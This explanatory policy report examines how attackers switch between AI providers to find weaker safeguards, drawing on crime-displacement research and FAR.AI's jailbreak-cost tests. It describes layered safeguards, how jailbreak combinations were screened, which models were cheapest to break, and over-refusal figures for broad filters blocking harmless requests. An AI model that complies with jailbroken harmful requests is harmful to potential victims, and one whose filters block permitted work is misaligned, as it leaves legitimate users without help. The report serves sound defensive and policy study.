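# How attackers switch between AI providers to find weaker safeguards, and whether safety standards should be common to all

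## Background: providers, endpoints and the safeguards between a user and a model

Provider shopping means trying several artificial intelligence (AI) services to find one that will help with a harmful task, such as writing malicious code, running a scam or operating a network of fake accounts. These services give access to large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write text and computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks alone. Safeguards are everything companies do to stop harmful use of their services. Each company chooses its own safeguards, so someone refused by one company may find another less strict.

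Suppose a thief wants a program that copies saved passwords from other people's computers. The first model he asks refuses. He opens an account with a second company, whose model explains in general terms what such programs do but won't write one. He then tries a third model through a small website that resells access to it, and this model writes the program and corrects it when it fails to run. The first two companies' safeguards worked, but the thief still got his program, and neither company can tell from its own records whether he did.

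In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, described an attacker's search for weaker safeguards as a race. Either the attacker finds a model weak enough to break, or they first settle for something less severe or attract enough attention for security staff to catch them. FAR.AI presented this as an expectation, since it tested models and did not follow real attackers.

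### Providers and endpoints

A provider is a company that lets others use an AI model, whether or not it built the model. Anthropic and OpenAI build models and sell access to them directly. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, Bedrock, so both companies are providers of those models.

An endpoint is one way to reach a model. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, has many. The public can use the Claude app, and programmers can use the developer interface, which lets their programs send requests to the model and get answers. Businesses can reach the same model through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Some firms build products on it, and their customers may use the model without knowing.

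The same model can have different safeguards at different endpoints. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page from October 2026, describes a scheme that relaxes the safeguards for security professionals whose identity and work Anthropic has checked. Organisations that use the developer interface are eligible for all three levels of access, but individual subscribers to the app can get only the lowest. On Bedrock, Anthropic restricted the scheme to organisations with an exemption from its data-retention rules, because Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated safety flags.

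When a developer builds a product on another company's model, the developer's choices also affect the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, recommends attaching a stable code to each end user's requests, so that OpenAI can block one abusive person without shutting down the whole product. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires these codes. Without one, the provider knows which company sent a request but not which of that company's customers wrote it. Developers can also add their own filters, and OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests either using its free moderation tool or building a custom system. Two products that run on the same model may therefore block different things, and abuse may be traceable to a person in only one of them.

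Providers sometimes release a single model at two levels of protection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply to use Mythos.

Providers have the least control when the endpoint is a copy of the model on the user's own machine. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, so anyone can download it and run it outside the developer's control.

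### The layers of safeguards

No single safeguard is reliable, so providers stack several, which engineers call defence in depth. According to an update on technical safeguards from the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), all current techniques have flaws, but layering them can offer much stronger protection. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report on FAR.AI's tests, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compare this approach to aircraft, which can land safely after one engine fails.

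The innermost layer is refusal training, in which developers teach a model, largely by example, to decline certain requests. According to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), companies show a model thousands of requests that it should not answer, and the model learns to recognise others like them. Some refusal behaviour may emerge without such training. xAI, which makes the Grok models, wrote in a safety framework that its models tend to refuse malicious requests even without safety-specific training data, though it was also developing training to make them refuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the passage and notes that xAI gives little detail.

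Training a model on examples does not prepare it for every way of asking for harmful help. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with something its safeguards should block, and people have kept finding new ones since chatbots first went on sale. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats training as the first line of defence but concludes that it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse.

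An input filter checks a request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user receives it. Both are usually classifiers, separate AI systems that sort text into categories such as harmless and harmful. The DeepMind paper describes them as standard for the most capable models, though they add delay and require more computing.

Each provider decides what its filters cover. xAI's 2025 framework mentions filters for questions about weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. The filters on Claude Fable 5.2 cover much more, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). They block most biology research tasks, the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. When they block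 a request, an older Claude model answers instead. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a milder response, in which the system can add instructions that steer the model's answer when a classifier flags a possible request for spam or malware.

Broad filters also catch harmless requests, an error researchers call over-refusal. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that they caught some harmless requests. Pogorelec reports that in early testing five months later, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the version before it, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic rated the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. If that is right, a large share of the earlier blocks affected people who posed no danger.

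Filters work on text that passes between the user and the model. A provider that runs the model can also monitor how it produces an answer. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Timm and colleagues recommend checking it, because signs that the model is about to help with something harmful may appear there first. The provider can also monitor the activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a request. Engineers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these numbers to detect harmful content. The DeepMind team developed probes because they cost less to run than a second language model that reads all the text. Timm and colleagues add that probes can be harder to get past than text filters but need careful calibration. A reseller that only passes text back and forth has no access to the activations, so it cannot add probes if the company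 running the model has not.

The checks above apply to one request or conversation, while account-level detection looks for patterns over time. *Preventing AI Misuse*, a guide from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the simplest form, in which the provider flags a user as high-risk if an input filter keeps blocking their requests, and may then warn them, reduce their access or ban them. OpenAI applies a version of this to organisations that use GPT-5 and later models through its developer interface. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests receives an error and a warning email, and if it continues past a deadline, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI can also use the optional codes to block a single end user, but its guide names only biology and chemistry as fields in which it currently does so.

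Some misuse looks harmful only in bulk, such as an influence campaign that uses fake accounts to post ten thousand political comments, each ordinary on its own. To find such cases, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account. Its investigators also compare their findings with outside reports and watch forums where criminals gather.

This work depends on stored data, which reduces customers' privacy. Many businesses had bought access with zero data retention, meaning that the provider keeps no record of their requests. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all traffic for 30 days, on its own endpoints and on those of its partners. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then immediately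 discards it will miss the pattern. Banks and other regulated firms objected. Anthropic responded with a design that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage and sends automated flags to the customer's staff, with no need for anyone at Anthropic to review them. This protects confidentiality, and it also leaves the customer's own security team to decide what to do about a suspicious pattern.

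The outermost layer is control over who may have an account. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the company asks some users for a government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. It asks only for a few uses, so most people never have to do this. Anthropic requires more for greater access. For the middle level of the cybersecurity scheme, a testing firm has to supply evidence such as an industry accreditation, and Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government. Anthropic also bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, among other reasons. A banned user can still open another account, or buy one from a reseller, unless something links the new account to the old one.

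### What a download removes

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so it is still present when someone downloads the model. The other safeguards run on the provider's computers. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware therefore faces no input or output filter, no monitoring of reasoning or activations, no identity check and no account that could be banned. Refusal training also offers weaker protection in this setting, because a person who holds the weights can interfere with how the model produces its answers or alter the model until it stops refusing.

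An open-weight model loses these safeguards when someone runs it privately, not simply because its weights are published. A company that hosts the model for paying customers can add filters, accounts and monitoring again, and some users will reach the model only through such a service. Whether a user meets any safeguards therefore depends on the endpoint as well as the model.

For an attacker, the most useful endpoint is an unrestricted sandbox, a place to draft and test harmful work where the model does not refuse and nobody notices. (AI developers also use "sandbox" for a different thing, a sealed environment for containing a model during tests, as in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.) A hosted model that answers everything is still a risky place to prepare a crime if its provider studies the logs. A model on the attacker's own computer leaves no logs with a provider, so it becomes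 an unrestricted sandbox once its refusals are removed.

### Policy, refusal and detection

The third model may have helped the thief because its provider's policy does not forbid such programs, or because the policy forbids them but the model failed to refuse. Either way, the provider may or may not find out later. Policy, refusal and detection are separate safeguards, and a provider can be strict in one and lax in another.

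Providers' policies differ partly for good reasons. In cybersecurity, the same help can serve a defender or an attacker, so *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a method for weighing requests, which providers can adapt to their own tolerance for risk, rather than a single rule. One provider's rules can also depend on the user. Anthropic lets approved testing teams develop exploits but blocks the general public from doing so on Fable. It forbids extortion and election interference for everyone.

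Refusal, in this comparison, means how reliably the model and its filters carry out the policy when someone tries to get round them. In tests in July 2026, FAR.AI found that some models cost more than a hundred times as much to defeat as others. But outsiders can find it hard to tell a weak refusal from a lenient policy. In spring 2026 the security firm LayerX told Anthropic about a way to make Claude attack a computer network, and it still worked weeks later. The Star pointed out that closing the gap might have stopped criminals but could also have stopped companies from testing their own defences.

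Detection is meant to catch misuse that the model failed to refuse. According to the same article, Anthropic's monitoring uncovered a team of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. Outsiders can test refusals by sending requests and counting how many the model answers, but they have no comparable way to test whether a provider would notice such a campaign. They depend on what the company discloses, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring.

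The policy question is whether each provider should keep setting its own safeguards or every provider of comparable models should have to meet a common minimum, called a safeguard floor. The answer depends on whether a floor would stop attackers or only send them to endpoints it doesn't cover, and on how much it would burden everyone else.

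## How an attacker chooses a model, and what happens when one provider tightens its safeguards

A provider that tightens its safeguards may see fewer harmful requests, but it can't tell whether the people who were sending them gave up or went elsewhere. Criminologists call it displacement when hardening one target or route moves harmful activity instead of stopping it. How much displacement a provider should expect depends partly on how attackers use AI services. They use them in at least four ways, which call for different remedies.

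### Four behaviours

The thief who wanted password-stealing code was searching for a model that would comply. Such a search is useful only if some models help more than others, and for fraud they do. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) measured which factors changed how actionable the answers were. The choice of model had the widest range of effects (4.82 on the study's scale), followed by how the user split up the request (2.86) and the type of fraud (1.92). The jailbreaking method made almost no difference (0.03). Larger and newer models did not consistently help more. Even the most helpful models rarely gave better information than a basic internet search would, so a fraudster who tries several models may gain little over one who never uses AI.

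An attacker can also divide a task among models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse several models together even when each is safe on its own.

Unlike an attacker still searching for a model, one who has been banned has lost a model that worked, perhaps partway through a job. They may move to another provider or return to the same one under a new name, depending largely on what a new account costs. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave called account bans weak for now because replacement accounts are cheap. He suggested a minimum deposit, which would make each lost account expensive without requiring customers to prove their identity.

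Other attackers stay with one provider and ask for a harmful task in parts that each look harmless. Stricter refusals at other providers don't affect them, and stricter refusals at their own may not either, because no single request warrants refusal. Catching them requires account-level detection. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) examines defences of this kind, and cites the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic uncovered as evidence that acting on linked accounts is feasible. Attackers can weaken these defences by spreading the work over many accounts, so the paper suggests making throwaway identities harder to obtain, for example through stronger identity or payment checks.

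### A simple model of the choice

The model of attacker choice below is this report's own simplification, and its numbers are invented. It covers the two behaviours in which an attacker picks one AI model over another: searching, and moving after a ban.

Each AI model has a value to the attacker, meaning how much its help is worth compared with working without it. Each also has a cost with three parts. Access covers the price of an account or of the hardware to run a downloaded model. Overcoming safeguards covers the time and money the attacker spends getting past refusals and filters. The expected loss from detection is the chance that someone notices, multiplied by what the attacker would then lose, which could be an account, weeks of work or their liberty. For each AI model:

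net gain = value − (access + overcoming safeguards + expected loss from detection)

The attacker picks the model with the largest net gain and gives up if every option is negative.

Suppose there are three models. Model A is the most capable, with a value of 100 and a cost of 90. Model B has a value of 80 and a cost of 30, and model C has a value of 50 and a cost of 5. The table shows the net gain from each model as the providers tighten their safeguards one after another.

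| Situation | A (value 100) | B (value 80) | C (value 50) | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs are 90, 30 and 5 | 10 | 50 | 45 | B |
| B's cost rises to 90 | 10 | −10 | 45 | C |
| C's cost then rises to 60 | 10 | −10 | −10 | A |
| A's cost then rises above 100 | below 0 | −10 | −10 | Gives up |

The attacker starts with B, which is neither the most capable model nor the easiest to misuse. FAR.AI argued in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the least secure models an attacker can reach. But an attacker also considers what a model can do. In the example, C is by far the easiest to misuse, yet the attacker ignores it while B is available at 30.

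When B's provider tightens its safeguards, the attacker switches to C, and their net gain falls only from 50 to 45. Potential victims may benefit more, because the attacker now works with a model worth 50 instead of 80. When C's provider also tightens its safeguards, the attacker switches to A, the most capable model. A's help is so hard to get that the attacker's net gain is only 10, but if the harm they can do depends on the quality of the help, C's tighter safeguards have made matters worse.

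Only raising A's cost above 100 stops this attacker. A model is safe from them when misusing it costs more than it is worth, so the cost must exceed 50 for C, 80 for B and 100 for A. More capable models therefore need more protection. A required minimum cost of 60 for every model would rule out C, but the attacker would go back to B for a net gain of 20. A minimum just above 100 would stop all misuse by this attacker, but C's provider would need about twice the protection its model requires, which would inconvenience its honest customers.

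A less determined attacker may react differently to the same changes. Suppose each model is worth half as much to them: 50, 40 and 25. They start with C, for a net gain of 20, and stay there when B tightens its safeguards. When C's cost rises to 60, every option has a negative net gain and they give up. That change stops the casual attacker but pushes the determined one towards the most capable model. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how many attackers of each kind there are and how much damage each would do, which can't be worked out from a model of how attackers choose.

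The choice model is a simplification. Real attackers learn how much effort, money and risk each AI model involves only by trying it, so some will stop before they find the best option and others will settle for the first model that works. Overcoming safeguards may take much less effort after the first time, because an attacker can reuse a jailbreak or pass it on. FAR.AI's dollar estimates for different models cover only the cost of defeating safeguards, not the cost of accounts or the risk of detection. The choice model also assumes that the attacker uses one AI model at a time, that providers do not react, and that no new models appear.

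### Detection at several providers

An attacker who tries several providers risks detection at each one. Suppose an attacker tries five providers, and each independently has a 10% chance of detecting them. The chance that all five miss the attacker is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one detects them is about 41%.

This is a weaker deterrent than it looks, because a provider acting alone can ban the attacker only from its own service, leaving them the other four. The chance that all five detect them is one in 100,000. If the provider that detects them warns the rest, and the others recognise the person and act, the 41% chance of being detected at least once becomes the chance of losing access everywhere. Sharing warnings therefore makes the attacker lose much more from each detection, even if no provider gets better at detecting misuse.

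The calculation overstates the chance of detection if the chances at different providers are not independent. An attacker careful enough to escape one provider will probably escape others that look for the same signs. In the extreme case, where the same people always escape, trying five providers is no riskier than trying one. Sharing warnings also spreads mistakes. If each provider wrongly flags 1% of its innocent users, someone who uses all five has nearly a 5% chance of at least one false flag. A provider that receives a warning would therefore do better to review the account than to close it automatically.

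The Cognitive Revolution's notes on the interview describe account reputation as missing from current defences. Developers may be slow to build it together. At a FAR.AI workshop, someone proposed that developers notify one another before training models that reason in a form people cannot read. The notice would have revealed no technical details, but developers still resisted because they feared leaking intellectual property. Gleave concluded that a third party will probably be needed. Warnings about abusive customers raise different commercial and privacy concerns, so this episode is only indirect evidence of how developers would respond to sharing them.

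### What research on crime says about displacement

Tightening safeguards at one provider achieves nothing if everyone it stops goes to another. People have long made the same objection to locks and police patrols, and criminologists have tested it. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder or riskier to commit in a particular setting. They looked for this displacement and for its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among places or targets the measure did not cover. They concluded that displacement did not usually occur.

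Many of the evaluations checked for several kinds of movement, so there were far more checks than studies. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports 572 checks, with displacement in 26% of them and diffusion in 27%. These percentages are shares of checks, so they do not mean that three quarters of offenders gave up. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, any displacement to nearby areas tended to be smaller than the gain from the measure.

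The averages are also less reassuring for AI because nearly half the checks concerned movement to other places, for which diffusion (37%) was more common than displacement (23%). Changing AI models is more like changing targets or tactics, and in both of those categories crime moved more often than the benefits spread, though the samples are small. For targets, researchers found displacement in 33% of 80 checks and diffusion in 24%. For tactics, they found displacement in 22% of 49 checks and diffusion in 12%.

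Some displacement also goes unnoticed. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing acknowledges that offenders may move to a jurisdiction that supplies no data, or to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

Its guide lists three things that make displacement more likely: strong motivation, familiarity with the alternatives, and other opportunities nearby. Career criminals and people who need money are more likely to look for a new target, while casual offenders often stop. When Sweden introduced new identification procedures for cheques, for example, cheque fraud fell sharply, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had turned to other likely crimes. This difference between offenders fits the two invented attackers, since one moves and the other gives up when the same option closes.

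Car theft is a closer parallel to a common standard, because the European Union required all new cars to have an electronic immobiliser, which prevents the engine from starting without the right key. *The engine immobiliser* (2016) used this rule to estimate that the device reduced car theft by about 40%, after accounting for thieves who switched to cars without one. Preventing one theft required fitting immobilisers to 34 cars at €50 each, a total of about €1,700.

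Researchers at Britain's Home Office compared countries in which car immobilisers became standard at different rates. According to a summary by Russell Webster, who writes about drugs and crime, the devices had little effect at first because thieves switched to older, unprotected cars. Once most cars had immobilisers, theft fell markedly. Their report, *Reducing criminal opportunity*, attributes between 25% and 50% of the fall in stolen vehicles up to 2013 to the devices. The researchers also found that vehicle security had not worked everywhere and could not alone explain the decline. Still, car theft suggests that displacement can be large when only some cars are protected and much smaller once most are.

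### What happens when police close an online market

A customer of an illegal website can switch to another just by finding its address, which is easier than finding an older car to steal. Studies of such websites are therefore a harder test of whether people give up rather than switch.

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) examines 24 closures of darknet markets, websites that people reach through anonymising software to trade drugs and other illegal goods. Some closed after police raids and others because their administrators stole customers' money. The researchers traced 133 million Bitcoin payments from 2011 to 2019 and estimated how many of a market's regular users would have returned had it stayed open. Five days after a closure, 85% of that number were trading on another market. Total trade recovered within nine days on average.

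The most active users were the most likely to migrate. Users who migrated had a median trading volume of about $3,900, ten times the median for those who did not. On average, two thirds of a closed market's migrants moved to the same new market, typically the one with the most trade.

Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, found a very different figure for dealers. They studied Operation Onymous, a police action in November 2014, by comparing three markets that it closed with two that survived. Only 6% of the dealers who had sold exclusively on the closed markets were selling on the surviving ones four weeks later, and only 8% after twelve weeks. Sales and the number of new dealers also fell on the surviving markets, an example of diffusion of benefits. But the effect lasted only about two months, and sales then rose well above their earlier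 level. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, which covers 39 markets, reports a similar pattern. The number of vendors fell by 627 after the operation and by 910 after a large market called Evolution closed, but neither event slowed the growth in vendor numbers.

The 85% and 6% figures differ partly because the researchers could trace different things. ElBahrawy and colleagues followed payments by regular buyers and sellers. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni followed dealers' names, so a dealer who took a new name or joined a market outside the study appeared to have quit.

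In July 2017 the American authorities closed a market called AlphaBay, while Dutch police secretly ran another, Hansa, for 27 days before shutting it. In *Lost in the Dream?*, Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) examined the 220 vendors who joined a third market, Dream Market, that July and August. They linked 131 to AlphaBay, Hansa or both, and about a third of those had changed their username, encryption key or both. The other 89 had no traceable past. Some were probably new to the trade, but others may have abandoned a valuable reputation to escape the police.

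Only 2% of the 220 could be traced to Hansa alone. Hansa's small size explains some of this, but van Wegberg and Verburgh also saw signs that the secret takeover had frightened vendors in a way that an ordinary closure does not. In the choice model, the takeover raised the expected loss from detection at every market, because the police might now be running any of them.

Studies of attack-for-hire sites can measure the harm itself as well as the movement of customers. For a few dollars a month, these sites flood a victim's internet connection or website with traffic until it stops working. Researchers count the attacks with decoy computers that attackers mistake for useful equipment. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of these counts to compare police actions. In April 2018 police closed Webstresser, then the largest site, and the market recovered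 within a few weeks. That December American authorities seized 15 web addresses and arrested three operators at once. Over the next ten weeks there were 27% to 37% fewer attacks than the researchers expected from earlier trends.

Customers moved to other sites after the December operation closed two of the three largest, and the third eventually held about 60% of the market. Smaller sites sometimes could not handle the new customers and stopped working properly. Operators also adapted. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one seized site was attracting heavy traffic again within three days, at an address that had been registered six months earlier and left unused.

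*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger operation that began in December 2022, when police seized 48 sites, half of those then operating. Just over half came back, typically within a day, but visits stayed 80% to 90% below their previous level. Attacks fell by 20% to 40% and recovered within about six weeks. Some of that fall may have been a normal Christmas dip. When police seized 11 sites the following May, all of them returned, and the researchers found no clear effect on attacks.

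The police also redirected visitors from the seized sites to a page that recorded their IP addresses. Of about 653,000 addresses recorded, 75% visited only one seized site and fewer than 1% visited more than ten. Most customers apparently had little experience of shopping around, although the records miss anyone who went straight to a surviving site. Vu and colleagues suggest that new sites or other methods of attack met the remaining demand. If so, the total number of attacks can recover even when many customers do not follow their old site.

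One British campaign curbed attacks without closing any site. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for these services that such attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped rising during the campaign, while attacks on American targets continued to grow. A credible warning about the law makes every site look riskier, so it gives customers less reason to switch than closing a single site does.

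### Where the comparison with AI fails

These studies suggest that hardening one target usually helps somewhat, that the most committed offenders are the most likely to switch targets, and that acting against many suppliers works better than acting against one. How far each finding applies to AI depends on how AI differs from the cases studied, and most of those differences make switching easier.

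Someone whom one AI company refuses can sign up with a well-known competitor in minutes without looking suspicious, because AI providers are lawful businesses that advertise for customers. A drug buyer who loses a darknet market, by contrast, has to find another that may be a fraud or a police trap. Chat services also work much alike, so a user who switches has little to learn. Two of the conditions that criminologists associate with displacement, familiarity and nearby opportunity, are therefore almost always present. Small attack-for-hire sites struggled to handle new customers, but a large AI provider could easily serve a few thousand more.

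Tightening safeguards also differs from closing a market because the provider keeps serving everyone else, and the attacker can remain a customer and use the same model for parts of the work that look harmless. A closure forces a market's regular users to decide whether to move, but someone whose request is refused may only ask for something slightly different.

AI models also vary widely in what they can do. One attack-for-hire site can replace another fairly well, so researchers can treat a move between sites as leaving the harm roughly unchanged. An attacker who moves to a weaker AI model may fail at the task, in which case the safeguards have worked even though displacement has occurred. One who moves to a stronger model, as in the example with A, may do more damage than before. The number of attackers who switch is therefore a poor measure of the effect on harm, which depends on which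 model they move to.

The encouraging averages in crime research come largely from ordinary crimes with many offenders, a good share of them casual. They may be a fair guide to small-scale fraud, but they are a much weaker guide to the behavior of a state hacking team or someone planning a chemical attack, because such people are few and highly motivated, and a single success could be disastrous. It is safer to assume that they will try every model within reach.

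A rule that requires immobilisers only in new cars still gradually phases out unprotected cars, because old cars are eventually scrapped. AI safeguards lack this advantage because a downloaded model does not wear out. It loses some of its appeal as newer models overtake it, but it can still do everything it could when it was downloaded. Gleave expects that if every American developer adopted the best current safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

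## How far safeguards differ between models: the comparative tests

The model of attacker choice above used made-up numbers, including one for the effort of getting past an AI model's safeguards. By the end of 2026, several organisations had measured that effort. Comparisons of different developers' safeguards had long been scarce. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, public leaderboards rank a new model's capabilities within hours of its release, while developers test its safety privately, against their own standards, and need not publish the results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that developers usually compare a model with its predecessor, so customers can see whether it has improved but not whether a competitor's is harder to misuse.

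### FAR.AI's test of four flagship models

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. The test sent requests through each company's developer interface, so either the company's filters there or the model itself could stop them.

Timm and colleagues assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical details with little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half openly state a harmful aim. FAR.AI generated most of the requests with an open-weight model that it had jailbroken. It also used open-weight models to rate the drafts, because proprietary models often refused to do so.

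Without a jailbreak, the four models looked much alike. FAR.AI sent every request ten times and counted it as answered if any of the ten responses complied. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. FAR.AI also asked each model to label the requests as harmful or harmless, and counted a blocked request as a "harmful" label. All but one of the 1,440 labels were "harmful". The models therefore barely differed in which requests they recognised as dangerous, but their refusals differed in how well they held up against jailbreaks.

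To test that, Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public papers, code and forums. These can combine in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced tester assembled by hand.

Running all 1,500 combinations on every request and every model would have taken more than two million attempts, so the team screened them in three stages, separately for each model and domain. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests, and then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. The team then tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain. FAR.AI called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 (75%).

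Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal in at least one domain for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The 500 combinations hand-picked by an experienced tester did much better against Grok and Gemini. Of these, 385 (77%) were universal in at least one domain for Grok and 231 (46%) for Gemini, but still none for Claude or GPT. The tester had not tailored the 500 to any particular model, so someone with the same experience could have expected to get past Grok's safeguards on the first or second try.

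Protection also depended on the domain. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, probably because companies filter biology most heavily. FAR.AI recorded how often each company's interface blocked a plain request before the model wrote anything. Google's interface blocked at least 97% of biology requests but no more than 3% in any other domain. xAI's blocked more than 80% in biology, 39% in chemistry and under 10% elsewhere, while Anthropic's blocked every request in every domain. OpenAI's blocked most requests in biology and cyber and a fifth or fewer in the other domains. GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted the attacks in those other domains, so a model can resist them without heavy blocking by the interface.

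FAR.AI's launch post overstates one result. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew out harmful information in every domain, but the technical report records no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, even with expert guidance. Grok 4.3 had done worse in biology, where ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

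### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are averages. FAR.AI divided what it spent on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The averages and jailbreak counts imply total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The launch post's lowest figure, $24 for cyberattacks on Grok, is the same kind of average for a single domain.

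A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, but has to pay for all the failures that come before it. An appendix to the technical report therefore estimates the cost of a single search. The imagined attacker takes combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. Survivors go through a longer check on 103 requests, and the attacker stops at the first one that proves reliable. FAR.AI chose 103 so that the check has only a 5% chance of passing a jailbreak whose true success rate is 75%, and an 80% chance of passing one whose rate is 85%. The estimate multiplies four quantities:

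expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one passes × correction for near-duplicates

Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and one combination in ten passes the short check (both numbers are invented). The attacker makes 8 attempts on every combination and 95 more on a tenth of them, an average of 17.5 per combination. If one combination in 50 passes both checks, the search costs 0.02 × 17.5 × 50, or $17.50. The correction applies when most of the successful combinations are small variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer separate chances than the raw count. A correction of 2 would double the cost to $35.

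With FAR.AI's real data, the method gives these costs of finding one universal jailbreak:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
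| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, it could estimate only a minimum cost of finding one. If 1,000 independent tries all fail, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about three in 1,000, and FAR.AI calculated what a search would cost at an upper limit derived this way. The $14,200 estimate therefore depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tried. It is the same wherever FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, so it can't show whether Claude or GPT has stronger safeguards. Someone using a different method might also pay less.

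FAR.AI's headline claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold compares Grok's average of $58 with this minimum. The table allows a more consistent comparison. Outside biology, the best two models cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini. The order of the models is more reliable than the exact dollar amounts. When FAR.AI varied the size and strictness of the short check, Grok's median cost ranged from $120 to $925 and Gemini's from $285 to $3,300, but Grok was always the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest. All the figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

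### Errors in the grading, and attacks the test left out

Three automated graders judged whether an answer was a success by checking that it complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful content. Five members of FAR.AI's team then labelled 600 answers to check the graders' accuracy. The graders wrongly counted as successes 2.3% of the answers that people judged unsuccessful, and missed 23.6% of those that people judged successful.

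FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks is probably too low, because a jailbreak must score at least 75% to qualify and the graders overlook about a quarter of successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that works on every request will score about 76% on average, and one that works on 90% of requests will score about 69% and fail to qualify. In biology the graders missed a third of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak might average only 67%. These estimates are rough, since graders may recognise the fullest answers more easily, and Grok 4.3's ten biological jailbreaks did reach the 75% threshold. Still, they make the clean results in biology less reassuring.

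The graders' miss rates for Gemini and Grok were nearly equal, so the errors are unlikely to have changed the order of those two. The check was less informative for Claude and GPT. FAR.AI's team read 100 answers from an earlier version of each and found no successful jailbreaks, so the graders had none to miss.

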